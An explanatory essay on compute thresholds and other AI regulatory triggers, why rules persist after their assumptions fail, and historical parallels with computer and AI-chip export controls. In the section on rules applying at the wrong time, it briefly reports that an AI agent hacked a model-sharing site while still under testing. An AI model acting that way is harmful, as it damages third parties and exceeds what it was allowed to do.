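# How AI Regulators Can Drop Rules Whose Assumptions No Longer Hold

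## What an AI rule assumes and what it means to abandon an assumption

Laws on artificial intelligence apply only to some models, and only from a particular point in a model's life. Legislators decide which models and what point based on assumptions about the technology. They may assume that a model built with more computing power is more capable, or that danger begins when outsiders get access. Because AI changes quickly, an assumption that was reasonable when the law passed can be wrong three years later, while the law is still in force. Abandoning the assumption requires changing both the law and how officials think, and one can change without the other.

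Four instruments have shaped the regulation of the most advanced models in Europe and the United States:

- The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The EU published it in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
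- California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced kind, to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, closely resembles SB 53. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
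- Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, contained an early and much-copied compute threshold: a fixed amount of computation in training above which a model or its developer falls under extra legal duties. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Training, running and releasing a model

The models these laws cover are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts those numbers. Developers begin with pre-training, a long run over an enormous body of text, images or other data that gives the model its general abilities. Post-training comes next and includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or do a job.

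A model is released when people outside the company can use it, by download or through an online service. SB 53 uses the word "deploy" for this. The EU's term is "placing on the market", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets as also covering a model that a company uses only in its own processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others.

Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate the total. A developer can start from the hardware:

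C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak which the run achieved. Or the developer can start from the model. For many large language models a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another of the Commission's examples took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100 and came to 6.5 × 10^23. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 5.7 million chip-hours, or about 24 days on 10,000 chips.

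The FLOP count used for the EU's heaviest duties includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. It also excludes the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, a technique called distillation, so a small model can gain ability from a large one without the large model's FLOP being added to its count.

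### Purpose, trigger, proxy and assumption

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

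The purpose of that presumption is to put closer scrutiny on models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. Its trigger, the event that makes the duties apply, is the crossing of 10^25 FLOP. Its proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for the capability legislators care about, is training compute. Its assumption is the factual claim linking the proxy to the purpose, which is that models above 10^25 FLOP are about as capable as the best in the world and models below it mostly are not.

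Rules in other fields have the same parts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cites American banking rules. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened scrutiny because regulators use size as a proxy for the damage a bank's failure would do.

EU legislators stated part of their assumption in *Recital 111* of the AI Act's preamble (also on the AI Act Service Desk), where they described compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". They tied this judgement to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. Compute had practical merits because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas testing requires a model and effects on society appear only once people use it. There are also fairly authoritative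 ways to measure compute, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check the figure.

The presumption relies on several beliefs, and one can be false while the others are true. If compute does not track capability, the rule fails its purpose. Other beliefs matter much less. For instance, the Commission accepts estimates of compute within a 30% margin of error. If the usual error turned out to be 50%, few classifications would change, because models differ in compute by factors of ten or a hundred.

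The assumption that 10^25 is the right threshold could only hold for a limited time. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects in its guidelines that this level will rise. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary by delegated act, a measure by which the Commission changes parts of an EU law under a power granted in that law.

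### How an assumption fails

A rule catches too much when its threshold covers cases that its drafters did not mean to include. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Only a few of them can be among the most advanced in the world. Providers of the rest may try to show that their models lack high-impact capabilities, but they bear the burden of proof, and the duties still apply while the Commission decides.

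A rule can also make the opposite error and miss what matters. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in September 2024, he objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models and warned that smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reportedly cost only $6 million, although the work leading up to it seems to have cost far more. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, an earlier version of the RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models, probably because of R1. A small model made powerful by some other method might still have escaped the rule. The final text does not include the tier.

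A rule can also cover the right models but apply at the wrong time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An agent can do this kind of damage while its developer is still testing it. Duties that start at release don't apply in time to prevent such damage, or any other harm from internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model before or without releasing it.

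These failures can occur together, and fixing one may worsen another. A compute threshold can cover dozens of unremarkable large models but miss a small dangerous one. If the regulator then raises the threshold to exempt the unremarkable models, it may also exempt additional dangerous ones.

### Four responses

Recalibrating a rule means changing its number but keeping what it measures. The Commission did this in 2025 with the lower compute threshold, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft and the final guidelines, shows that the threshold rose from a suggested 10^22 FLOP to 10^23. The Commission kept compute as the measure but changed its mind about which models to calibrate against. It explained that several of its reference models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research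 non-profits, and that such models were not typical of those the Act should cover.

Supplementing a rule means keeping its proxy and adding other criteria. The AI Act already has such a provision. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP, based on criteria such as its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone. They think that, if legislators use it at all, it works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who may deserve a closer look.

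Replacing a rule means swapping its proxy or trigger for a different one. The original RAISE Act used compute to define a "large frontier developer", which has additional obligations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment used annual revenue above $500 million instead. But the amended text from the New York State Senate still uses compute to define a frontier model, as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

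Repeal ends a rule without replacing it, as happened to Executive Order 14110, but laws also use the word when they replace a rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article 44-B and adds a new article 44-B in the same sentence. Although this is formally a repeal, it replaced one set of duties for frontier developers with another.

### Changing the text and changing the belief

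All four responses change a legal text. Unlearning happens when an organisation deliberately discards a belief or routine so that its staff stop acting on it. An organisation that loses a belief by accident, when the people who held it leave, has forgotten it rather than unlearned it.

Policymakers can keep believing a rule's assumption after the rule is revoked. CSIS finds that the compute threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110 remains the reference point for most state bills, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act use its figure of 10^26. The revocation was part of a broad turn towards deregulation, so it gave state legislators little reason to change their minds about compute. However, their use of the same figure is weaker evidence that they share the assumption than it seems, because legislators also copy one another for consistency. SB 53 directs officials who review its definitions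 to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards.

The reverse has happened with the EU's threshold, which has stayed in the text while belief in it has weakened. In July 2025 the Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the same month that many saw the 10^25 figure as outdated and that France and Germany wanted a higher one. The Commission can make that change without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, and the version of Article 51 dated 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Meanwhile the rule covers more and more models without being amended. This is an example of policy drift, in which a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes because the world has changed.

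Officials can partly abandon an assumption even while the rule based on it remains in force. When a provider contests its classification, the Commission's guidelines let staff consider how far the model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold and its actual or expected benchmark scores. Staff who no longer trusted the threshold could give more weight to the scores. The provider would still have to notify the Commission within two weeks and make its case, so both sides would continue to spend time on the old assumption.

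### The order of the work

The first step is to record what the rule assumes. The record is most useful if it also names signposts, meaning observable events or measurements that would show an assumption is failing. California's legislators made a start in SB 53 by writing into its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

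Someone then has to test the assumptions against evidence. SB 53 gives part of this job to California's Department of Technology, which must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. If an assumption has failed, the regulator decides whether to recalibrate, supplement, replace or repeal the rule, and looks for a lawful way to do it, such as a delegated act in the EU or a new statute in California. The last step is to change practice. Officials can keep using forms, checklists and job descriptions based on the old assumption, and keep their old habits, after the law has changed.

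## Why outdated rules survive

Rules whose reasons have gone often survive because nobody with the power to change them has enough to gain from doing so. Legislators rarely make a decision to keep them. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in welfare policy and the organisation of government. Some argue that rules become harder to change over time, and others that some politicians benefit from leaving an old rule alone. A rule may also survive because it still works.

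### The rising cost of turning back

Path dependence means that earlier choices tend to become harder to abandon over time. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it rises to 3/4. The mix of colours eventually settles, but it can settle at almost any proportion, and the early draws influence the result most. Economists call this process "increasing returns" because each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive.

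Pierson argues that four sources of increasing returns, which the economist Brian Arthur described in his work on technology, are common in politics. All four could apply to a compute threshold.

Set-up costs are the money and effort needed to start something. The European Commission had to write guidance on counting FLOP, and developers had to learn to report in its terms. Pierson argues that such investment matters to later decisions, even though it has already been spent, because it still yields benefits, whereas a replacement needs new investment before it yields any.

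People learn to apply a rule more easily as they use it. Officials who have checked many compute estimates will check the next one faster, but they will have had no practice judging a test of what a model can do.

A rule is more valuable when other jurisdictions coordinate on the same one. A developer that works in both California and New York can count its training operations once, because both states use a threshold of 10^26 operations. If a third state chose a different measure, the developer would have to do a separate calculation.

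People tend to support whichever standard they expect others to adopt. A legislator who expects a 10^26 threshold to become the American norm has a reason to put it in a bill, and the bill then makes that norm more likely.

Training compute is fairly easy to estimate, so a compute threshold has modest set-up costs and takes little learning. Coordination seems to be a stronger reason the threshold survives. If so, a single state will find it hard to abandon the 10^26 threshold, but several states could do so together fairly easily.

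The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people stay stuck with bad choices for long, because anyone in a market who sees a better option can profit from it. Pierson replies that politics mostly lacks this way of correcting mistakes. No rival regulator can take over the customers of a bad one, politicians focus on the short term, and the voting rules of most political institutions favour the status quo. It is also hard to tell whether a policy is working, and people tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and filter out the rest. A regulator who believes that compute tracks capability could dismiss a powerful small model as an oddity.

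### How a surviving rule can change

A rule can survive while its effect changes. The usual terms for this come from Jacob Hacker, Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, social scientists who study how institutions change gradually.

The EU's compute threshold, discussed earlier, is an example of drift because its text stayed the same as the world changed. Another is the American minimum wage, an example that *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) takes from Hacker and Pierson. The law sets the wage in dollars, so inflation lowers its real value unless Congress raises it.

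In layering, legislators put a new rule on top of an old one. Li (2015) cites the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health law, which added to the existing insurance system. Some people who shared its goals opposed it because they feared it would entrench that system and block a simpler one.

Conversion means putting an existing rule to a new use. The Commission comes close to this when it applies "placing on the market" to some models that a company uses only internally.

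Displacement occurs when new rules replace old ones. As Callander and Martin recount, existing traffic regulations were not written with cars in mind, and the spread of cars in the early twentieth century led to a surge in deaths in American cities. Legislators changed the rules in ways that helped drivers more than pedestrians.

Of these four, layering is the easiest to mistake for abandoning an assumption. Suppose legislators add a revenue test to a compute threshold because the threshold catches too many small companies. Those companies stop complaining, and legislators no longer face pressure to ask whether compute still indicates capability.

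### Who gains from a decaying rule

Policy drift usually benefits someone. When inflation erodes the minimum wage, employers gain what workers lose, so the two sides can't agree on a repair. Callander and Martin use the term "policy decay" for changes that make everyone worse off. Their example is American securities regulations from an era of stocks and bonds, which were inadequate for monitoring the market for mortgage-backed securities and credit default swaps before the 2008 financial crisis.

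One might expect politicians to repair decay promptly, since it hurts them all. In the simplest version of Callander and Martin's mathematical model they do, but one side gets paid for it. The model has a proposer, who decides what comes to a vote, and a voter, whose consent the proposer needs. A policy has an ideological position x and a quality q, which is zero at best and falls as the policy decays. The voter's ideal position is x = 0, and the proposer's is somewhere to the right. In the version that is easiest to calculate, the voter's satisfaction is

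u = −αx² + q

where α measures how much the voter cares about ideology. If decay lowers quality by λ, the proposer can offer to restore it in exchange for moving the policy to the right. The voter will accept any position up to the one that feels exactly as bad as living with the decay:

x_new = √(x_old² + λ/α)

If α and λ both equal 1 and the policy starts at the voter's ideal, one round of decay and repair moves it to 1, and the next three rounds move it to 1.41, 1.73 and 2. A proposer whose ideal is 2 therefore gets exactly the policy it wants after four rounds, even though decay hurt both sides equally.

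In this version decay never lasts, but Callander and Martin also examine several obstacles to the bargain that allow it to last. If making a proposal takes time or effort, the proposer does better to wait until the damage is large enough to win a bigger concession. Decay can also last if the voter learns about it before the proposer does. The proposer then has to guess how bad the decay is and sometimes asks for too much, and the voter refuses if the latest damage is small. As a result, politicians respond quickly to a sudden crisis but let a slow one build up.

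*Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025) gives elections as another reason outdated rules survive. Voters tend to blame the party in power when things go badly, so the opposition can gain by blocking a repair it would otherwise welcome. In February 2024, for example, Republican senators blocked a border security bill that included many measures their party had long wanted. Donald Trump, then the front-runner for the party's presidential nomination, had argued that passing it would help President Biden win re-election.

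These models are theoretical, and the cases illustrate them without testing them, but they suggest what to expect of AI rules. A compute threshold gradually loses accuracy as developers get more capability from the same computation, and developers and specialist officials will notice before most legislators do. Under the model, politicians will neglect this kind of decay. But a threshold can also fail in ways that are closer to drift. If a fixed number covers more companies each year, those companies lose, while people who wanted broader regulation get it without a vote and have no reason to agree to a change.

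Legislators could avoid the bargaining by letting an agency fix outdated rules. Callander and Martin argue that whoever controls the agenda may resist this because they would lose the chance to extract concessions. Delegation also doesn't guarantee that a rule gets fixed. EU legislators gave the Commission the power to change the 10^25 threshold, but it was still the same in July 2026.

### How often governments end what they started

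Research on policy termination asks why governments so seldom end their own programmes. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, offered six reasons why government organisations and policies last so long. Later writers usually list them as follows:

- Intellectual reluctance: officials dislike thinking about endings, which can look like an admission of failure.
- Institutional permanence: governments design organisations to last.
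- Dynamic conservatism: an organisation that has met its goal, or failed to, finds a new one.
- Anti-termination coalitions: staff join forces with the people who benefit from a policy.
- Legal obstacles: ending a policy takes formal procedures, and opponents can go to court.
- High start-up costs: politicians must spend effort and goodwill on the ending, and often on a replacement too.

Several of these overlap with Pierson's account, but the coalition adds to it. Consultants and auditors who sell compliance work based on a compute threshold would have a financial reason to defend it, even if it no longer picked out the right models. DeLeon proposed giving agencies incentives to evaluate their own programmes and end the deficient ones. Researchers have done little to test the theory, and the description of a later APPAM conference panel, *An Exploration of Policy and Program Termination*,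 called deLeon's hypothesis "under-tested".

There are better figures on how long government agencies last, though two studies give very different ones. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports that Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of US federal agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 found that only 27 of 421 had ended. More than half of the 421 did not exist in 1923, so a fairer measure is the share of the 1923 agencies that had ended by 1973, which was about 15%. Lewis found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, although Lewis gives it as 62%.

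Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose the sample. Kaufman used lists of agencies from 1923 and 1973, so he missed many short-lived agencies that were created and abolished between those years. He also included only agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer from termination than independent ones. Lewis defined termination broadly. He counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and function in a reorganisation, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere.

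That definition matters because a rule can outlive the agency that enforces it. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. Lewis accepts that governments rarely give up an activity once they have legislated for it. Rules could therefore last a long time even if agencies turn over often, but neither study counted rules.

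Lewis's findings on why agencies end may carry over better. An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party than the president in office at its creation. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, similarly judged ideology a more important reason for terminations than cost or inefficiency. Executive Order 14110 fits this pattern, since a Democratic president issued it and his Republican successor revoked it on the day he took office.

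### The 10^26 figure from 2023 to 2026

The order's compute threshold has outlasted the order itself. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call the order the first living example of such a threshold. The same figure has since appeared in state bills and laws and in the AI Diffusion Rule, a federal export regulation on AI chips and models.

| Instrument | Date | Use of 10^26 | What the drafters changed |
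|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Identifies models that developers must report | Introduced the figure |
| California's SB 1047, first version | February 2024 | Defines the models the bill covers | Nothing in the figure or its unit |
| SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | August 2024 | Same | Added a minimum computing cost of $100 million and a category for fine-tuned models |
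| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Defines the frontier for export controls | Gave the figure a new purpose |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Defines a frontier model | Added a yearly review of the definitions |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended | March 2026 | Defines a frontier model | Used revenue in place of compute to define a large developer |

The first version of SB 1047 seems to have copied both the number and the unit of its threshold from the executive order, since both texts count "integer or floating-point operations". California's legislators then examined the definition closely enough to add a cost test, so that the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. But computing gets cheaper, so over time a developer could have trained a model above 10^26 for less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered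 it. Adding the cost test narrowed the bill's coverage but did not establish whether 10^26 was the right figure.

The AI Diffusion Rule more plausibly reflects a fresh judgement. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule aimed to keep a large group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier, and that its threshold of 10^26 was ten times the compute of models such as GPT-4. That is a reason for setting the threshold that far above existing models, but it assumes that compute measures how far ahead a model is.

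In SB 53 and the RAISE Act, legislators again kept the 10^26 threshold while changing the provisions around it. Drafters more likely copied the number for consistency than compared it with current models and found it suitable, although the match alone does not prove that nobody checked. A threshold for reporting to the government, one for safety duties and one for export controls would need to cover different models, so it would be a coincidence if 10^26 were the best choice for all three.

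Pistillo and colleagues support compute thresholds as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and they want a mechanism for updating the thresholds. Of the state laws, SB 53 comes closer to that advice because of its yearly review.

### Whether survival shows that a rule is useful

The 10^26 threshold may have lasted because it works, but a regulator should treat a rule's long life as weak evidence in its favour. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be terminated than those that met them. Replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created. This evidence, too, concerns agencies rather than rules.

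A shared threshold saves developers from having to satisfy several definitions, and it would do so equally well at 10^25 or 10^27. It can therefore remain useful to developers even if it fails to catch dangerous models.

On the other hand, AI rules may be too young to be locked in at all. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, argue that political scientists have paid too little attention to how fragile inherited policies are, and the short history of AI law supports them. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. New York amended the RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it and nine months before it takes effect, and the EU amended the AI Act two years after publishing it. Increasing returns take time to build up, and companies and officials have had little time to invest in any of these laws.

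Only the 10^26 figure has lasted, and only since October 2023. Convenience could explain its survival just as well as lock-in. The evidence for lock-in would be clearer if legislators accepted that 10^26 no longer identifies the right models but kept it because changing it would be too disruptive. California may provide an early test. If the first yearly review of SB 53's definitions recommends a different measure, legislators will have to weigh accuracy against consistency with New York.

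## How regulators handled earlier rules that technology overtook

Three older American rules relied on technical facts that later changed. One limited exports of powerful computers, one banned cancer-causing additives from food, and one let investigators obtain old emails without a warrant. The computer rule most resembles today's compute thresholds, because officials used calculating speed as a proxy for military usefulness. The Commerce Department, which administered that rule, now controls exports of AI chips and has had some of the same problems.

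### Export limits on powerful computers

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft and missiles, so the United States has long restricted who can buy them. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other major supercomputer maker, to coordinate sales to other countries. According to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998), the system worked until the mid-to-late 1980s. Supercomputers were large and rare and needed long-term support from the seller, so a foreign laboratory would have found it hard to acquire and run one in secret.

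By the early 1990s the Commerce Department was rating computers by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Training compute, by contrast, is a total number of operations. In 1992 the department required a licence to export any computer rated above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The limit could serve its purpose only if serious computing power came in a single machine that the United States could refuse to sell, and officials assumed that it did.

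Ordinary chips soon caught up with the old supercomputers. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000. Users also learned to network ordinary computers into clusters that work together on one problem. A buyer could therefore get around a limit on single machines by importing a hundred small ones.

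As chips got faster, the government raised the limit seven times between 1993 and 2002, and from 1996 it set different limits for four tiers of countries. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered countries of moderate concern in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

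| Date | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, civilian users | Tier 3 limit, military users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 (no tiers yet) | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 (no tiers yet) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No licence needed | 85,000 | 85,000 |
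| January 2002 | No licence needed | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, and the last five increases came within 30 months. Part of the February 2000 change took effect on 14 August of that year, and the president announced the next increase 16 days later, on 30 August.

None of this dealt with clusters. In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000. *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, compared this with the new tier 3 limit of 28,000 and called the control system ineffective. A buyer in China could legally import the parts for a system with two and a half times the limit.

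A limit of 70,000 would not have solved the problem either. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure even of a single computer. The figure depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and left out how fast a machine fetched data from memory or moved it between processors. As a result, two computers with the same real performance could face different rules.

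The 70,000 figure is also theoretical, however, and overstates what a cluster could do. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a stand-alone high-performance computer. The old assumption had therefore failed for problems that split easily into separate parts, but a large single machine still gave its owner an advantage on other problems.

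### How long officials kept a measure they distrusted

Years before the audit, a 1995 Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had concluded that changes in computing made MTOPS a poor benchmark for export control. The government still used the study to justify higher limits measured in MTOPS. The researchers judged that nobody could control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, yet officials set the limit for military users in tier 3 at 2,000 and could not explain why, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). GAO also criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence about which computers could be controlled.

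The 1996 increase cut the number of computer export licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which is hard to tell in a country like China. News then emerged that 17 American computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring the president to report to it before raising the limit for tier 3. The president had to explain how available such computers were from other countries, what military uses they had at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department of any planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials then had ten days to object. The president could raise this notification level, but at first only after a six-month wait.

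The reports did not meet these requirements. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, although a government-commissioned study had listed 172 at or below the new limit. It also did not mention that clusters had already passed that limit. To justify raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, the president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available, and named ten companies. GAO auditors contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one. The prediction came from the computer industry, and a letter from an industry coalition had prompted the increase. Commerce officials said they had done no formal study of foreign availability because industry had made its case informally.

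The Commerce Department rejected these criticisms and said its review had been thorough. The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but argued that clusters made the controls futile. That is a reasonable argument for ending the controls, but not for choosing 190,000 MTOPS as the new threshold. It also leaves open how much military computing capability the increase made available abroad, since computers at or below that threshold met 98% of the US Defense Department's computing needs.

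GAO suggested that Congress consider barring further changes until the executive branch fully complied with the law. GAO's summary page for *Export Controls* (2002) lists the suggestion as closed and not implemented. The reporting requirement produced a good public record of weak reasoning, but Congress attached no penalty to a weak report, and the increases went ahead.

The 1997 law may also have prolonged the use of MTOPS. When President Clinton raised the limit in January 2001, he said he supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but kept them because of the law. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in 2002 that replacing the measure would require a change in statute. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions. Yet in 2006 the president replaced MTOPS by sending Congress the usual report while the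 1997 law was still in force, so the legal obstacle seems to have been smaller than officials had believed.

### The change to weighted teraflops

The replacement came more than ten years after the Stanford study. The Commerce Department convened an expert panel in 2004. In December 2005 the United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new measure called adjusted peak performance. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, added the measure to American rules in April 2006 with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*.

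The unit is the weighted teraflop, or WT. A teraflop here means a trillion floating-point operations per second, and the formula counts only high-precision ones. It also gives different weights to different processors:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × S

V is the speed in teraflops of the vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and S is the speed of all other processors. The new limit was 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary machine at 2.5, so a buyer could get three times as much speed from ordinary processors before needing a licence. The bureau based the weights on a rough comparison of how the two kinds of computer performed across a range of applications.

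Officials changed the rule's aim as well as its unit. They stopped trying to control clusters of common parts, noting that Chinese clusters already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. They concentrated instead on special-order machines that few companies could build. By then the control affected very few sales. The bureau expected the new limit to reduce licence applications by six, or 90%, over six months.

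The reasoning behind the number was still hard to check. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented how they arrived at 0.75. Of the 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that military uses were too many and changed too fast to list in full. That may be true, but the president had not told Congress so or asked to be excused from the requirement to list them.

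The regulations still exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a rule on notifying Congress. Officials had "repeatedly overlooked" this exemption when they raised the main limit. By 2006 no computer that slow was still under that control, and the bureau deleted the exemption. Another limit, for countries under anti-terrorism controls, stood at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. The bureau ran the new formula on a 386, rounded up and wrote 0.00001 WT into the rules. This changed the unit but left the limit at about the speed of the same obsolete chip.

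The new limit also became outdated. The Wassenaar partners agreed in December 2009 to raise it, and the president's report reached Congress fourteen months later, according to an official notice in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### AI chips since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the bureau restricted exports of advanced chips to China, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes. This time the rule took account of how chips work together. A chip needed a licence if it met two tests:

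- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The second test was the interconnect limit. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips constantly pass results to one another, so officials reasonably assumed that a chip with slower connections would be much less useful for training.

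Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because it could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1, and its engineers wrote software to make up for the slower connections.

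The bureau published a revised rule on 25 October 2023, about a year after the first, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). The revision dropped the interconnect limit and kept the processing limit of 4,800, so the A800 now needed a licence. It also added a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area. Without this measure, a company could have escaped the limit by selling several small chips instead of a large one.

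Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less processing power but fast memory, a combination that suits running a model better than training one. The US government required licences for it in April 2025. When a limit is published, manufacturers know exactly what to avoid, and a chip designer can respond within months. The people who set the MTOPS limit had worried less about this than about what buyers might assemble.

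All these rules also assumed that a company must receive a chip to benefit from it. But a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. The bureau had already addressed remote use in a 2006 rule, which barred nationals of six countries, including Iran and North Korea but not China, from using certain exported computers "either physically or computationally".

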